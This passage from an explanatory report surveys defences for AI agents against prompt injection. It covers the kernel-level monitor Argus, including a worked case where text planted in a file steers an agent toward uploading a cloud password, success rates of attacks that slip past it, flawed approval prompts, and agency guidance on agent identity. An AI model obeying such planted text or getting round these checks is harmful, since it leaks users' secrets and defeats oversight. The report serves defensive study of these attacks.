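Kashyap and colleagues' own defence, Argus, works in the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, no matter how an attacker words the injection. Developers can add Argus to an existing agent without rewriting it, whereas CaMeL needs a new structure around the model.

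Argus records the user's request and identifies the files and sites it mentions. It lets the agent work freely inside the project folder but pauses riskier operations, such as sending data out or deleting older files. If the request doesn't clearly cover an operation, a separate language model checks whether it fits the task. Argus then either allows the operation or stops only the program responsible, so the agent can carry on. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

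For example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and text planted in a file leads the agent to try to upload a cloud password. Argus lets the agent read the password but marks the program that read it and any program that later receives the data. When a marked program tries to connect to an outside server, Argus pauses it, finds nothing in the user's request to justify the upload, and shuts it down. Argus runs this check even if the destination is an approved site.

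The researchers ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once:

| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

Argus lowered task completion by an average of only 0.7 points. The breakdown by type of attack shows that most of the security totals leave out 15 attempts to disable Argus, none of which worked on any model. The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 includes them and would be about 44% without them. Of all 126 attacks against GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 77 and CaMeL stopped 69, so Argus's lead is small.

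Argus did best when an attack involved an unusual operation, such as running an attacker's command. It did much worse when planted text in web pages, files or search results led to operations that resembled ordinary work. With GPT-5.1, between 53% and 80% of those attacks succeeded. Six further attacks probed Argus's own rules, and half of them succeeded against three of the four models. In these difficult cases, the second language model often makes the decision, so a supposedly strict limit on the operation depends on that model's judgement.

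Argus would still have helped with the Copilot flaw. It would have let Copilot edit the settings file, which was in the project folder, but checked the command Copilot ran afterwards. It wouldn't have helped with Comet, because clicks inside a browser don't appear as separate operations in the kernel. Argus also runs only on Linux and can't follow an attack across several independent agents.

### Approval prompts

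An approval prompt stops the model from proceeding until someone approves the action, but it protects the system only if that person notices the problem.

Like Invariant Labs and Supabase, Meta doubts that users always read prompts carefully, and mentions the risk of a user "blindly confirming" a warning. These are observations from people who build or test agents, not measurements of how often users approve something harmful. But there is good reason to expect careless approval, because if one request in 1,000 is hostile, someone who approves everything will be right 999 times and will learn that reading the prompts is a waste of time.

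There is stronger evidence that some approval prompts don't protect even users who read them carefully. Huang and colleagues found prompts that hid part of a long entry unless the user scrolled sideways, and Kiro loaded its changed settings whatever the user answered.

Better prompts would state the consequences of an action. OpenAI advises companies to show the proposed effect, the data or system it affects and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. "Send 43 members' phone numbers to an address you have never written to?" would probably make Marta stop, while "Use Gmail?" gives her little information. Prompts like this need to be rare, which is another reason for hard limits, since an agent doesn't have to ask about things it can't do.

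Approval prompts are no use when an agent works overnight with nobody there to answer them. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise such agents. Those systems would not get tired as people do, but an attacker might fool them too.

### What hard limits cost

People want agents largely because they can deal with the unexpected. Marta might ask hers to read the concert hall's email and do whatever it requires. CaMeL's planning model can't write a program for that request, because the steps depend on an email it can't access. The program could include a few possible actions and choose between them based on the email, but it couldn't take an action that wasn't already included. OpenAI warns that strict controls can also push people towards less controlled tools if they make legitimate work difficult.

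Some designers accept this loss openly. In June 2025 eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich published safer designs for agents. The designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", according to the abstract quoted in Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The researchers consider this a valuable trade-off. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that the loss tends to shrink as models improve, because stronger models write better plans.

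This reply is convincing for a company agent that handles invoices or support tickets, where developers know the steps in advance, but less so for a general assistant. Still, the tasks hampered most are those in which a stranger's text determines what happens next, and these are also the most dangerous to leave unsupervised. It seems reasonable for the agent to propose the steps for such tasks and let the user choose.

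### Official guidance on agent identity and permissions

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The joint guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant with access to a whole mailbox.

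The agencies describe an imaginary purchasing agent with access to a company's payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent uses its own valid identity. The agencies also warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts, and against using keys that never change or are shared by several agents.

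The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project on giving agents their own identities. The project would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. It would initially cover agents inside companies but not those from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

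CAISI, part of NIST, separately asked for comments on agent security. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that existing security principles still apply but need adapting, and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Several companies asked for agents to have unique identities, limited permissions and credentials that can be cancelled at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

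Giving an agent its own identity lets a company see which agent acted and for whom, and cut off that agent without locking out its user. It doesn't show whether the agent was following its user's instructions or a stranger's, because a fooled agent presents the same valid credentials. Among other things, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to limit the damage after an injection, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.
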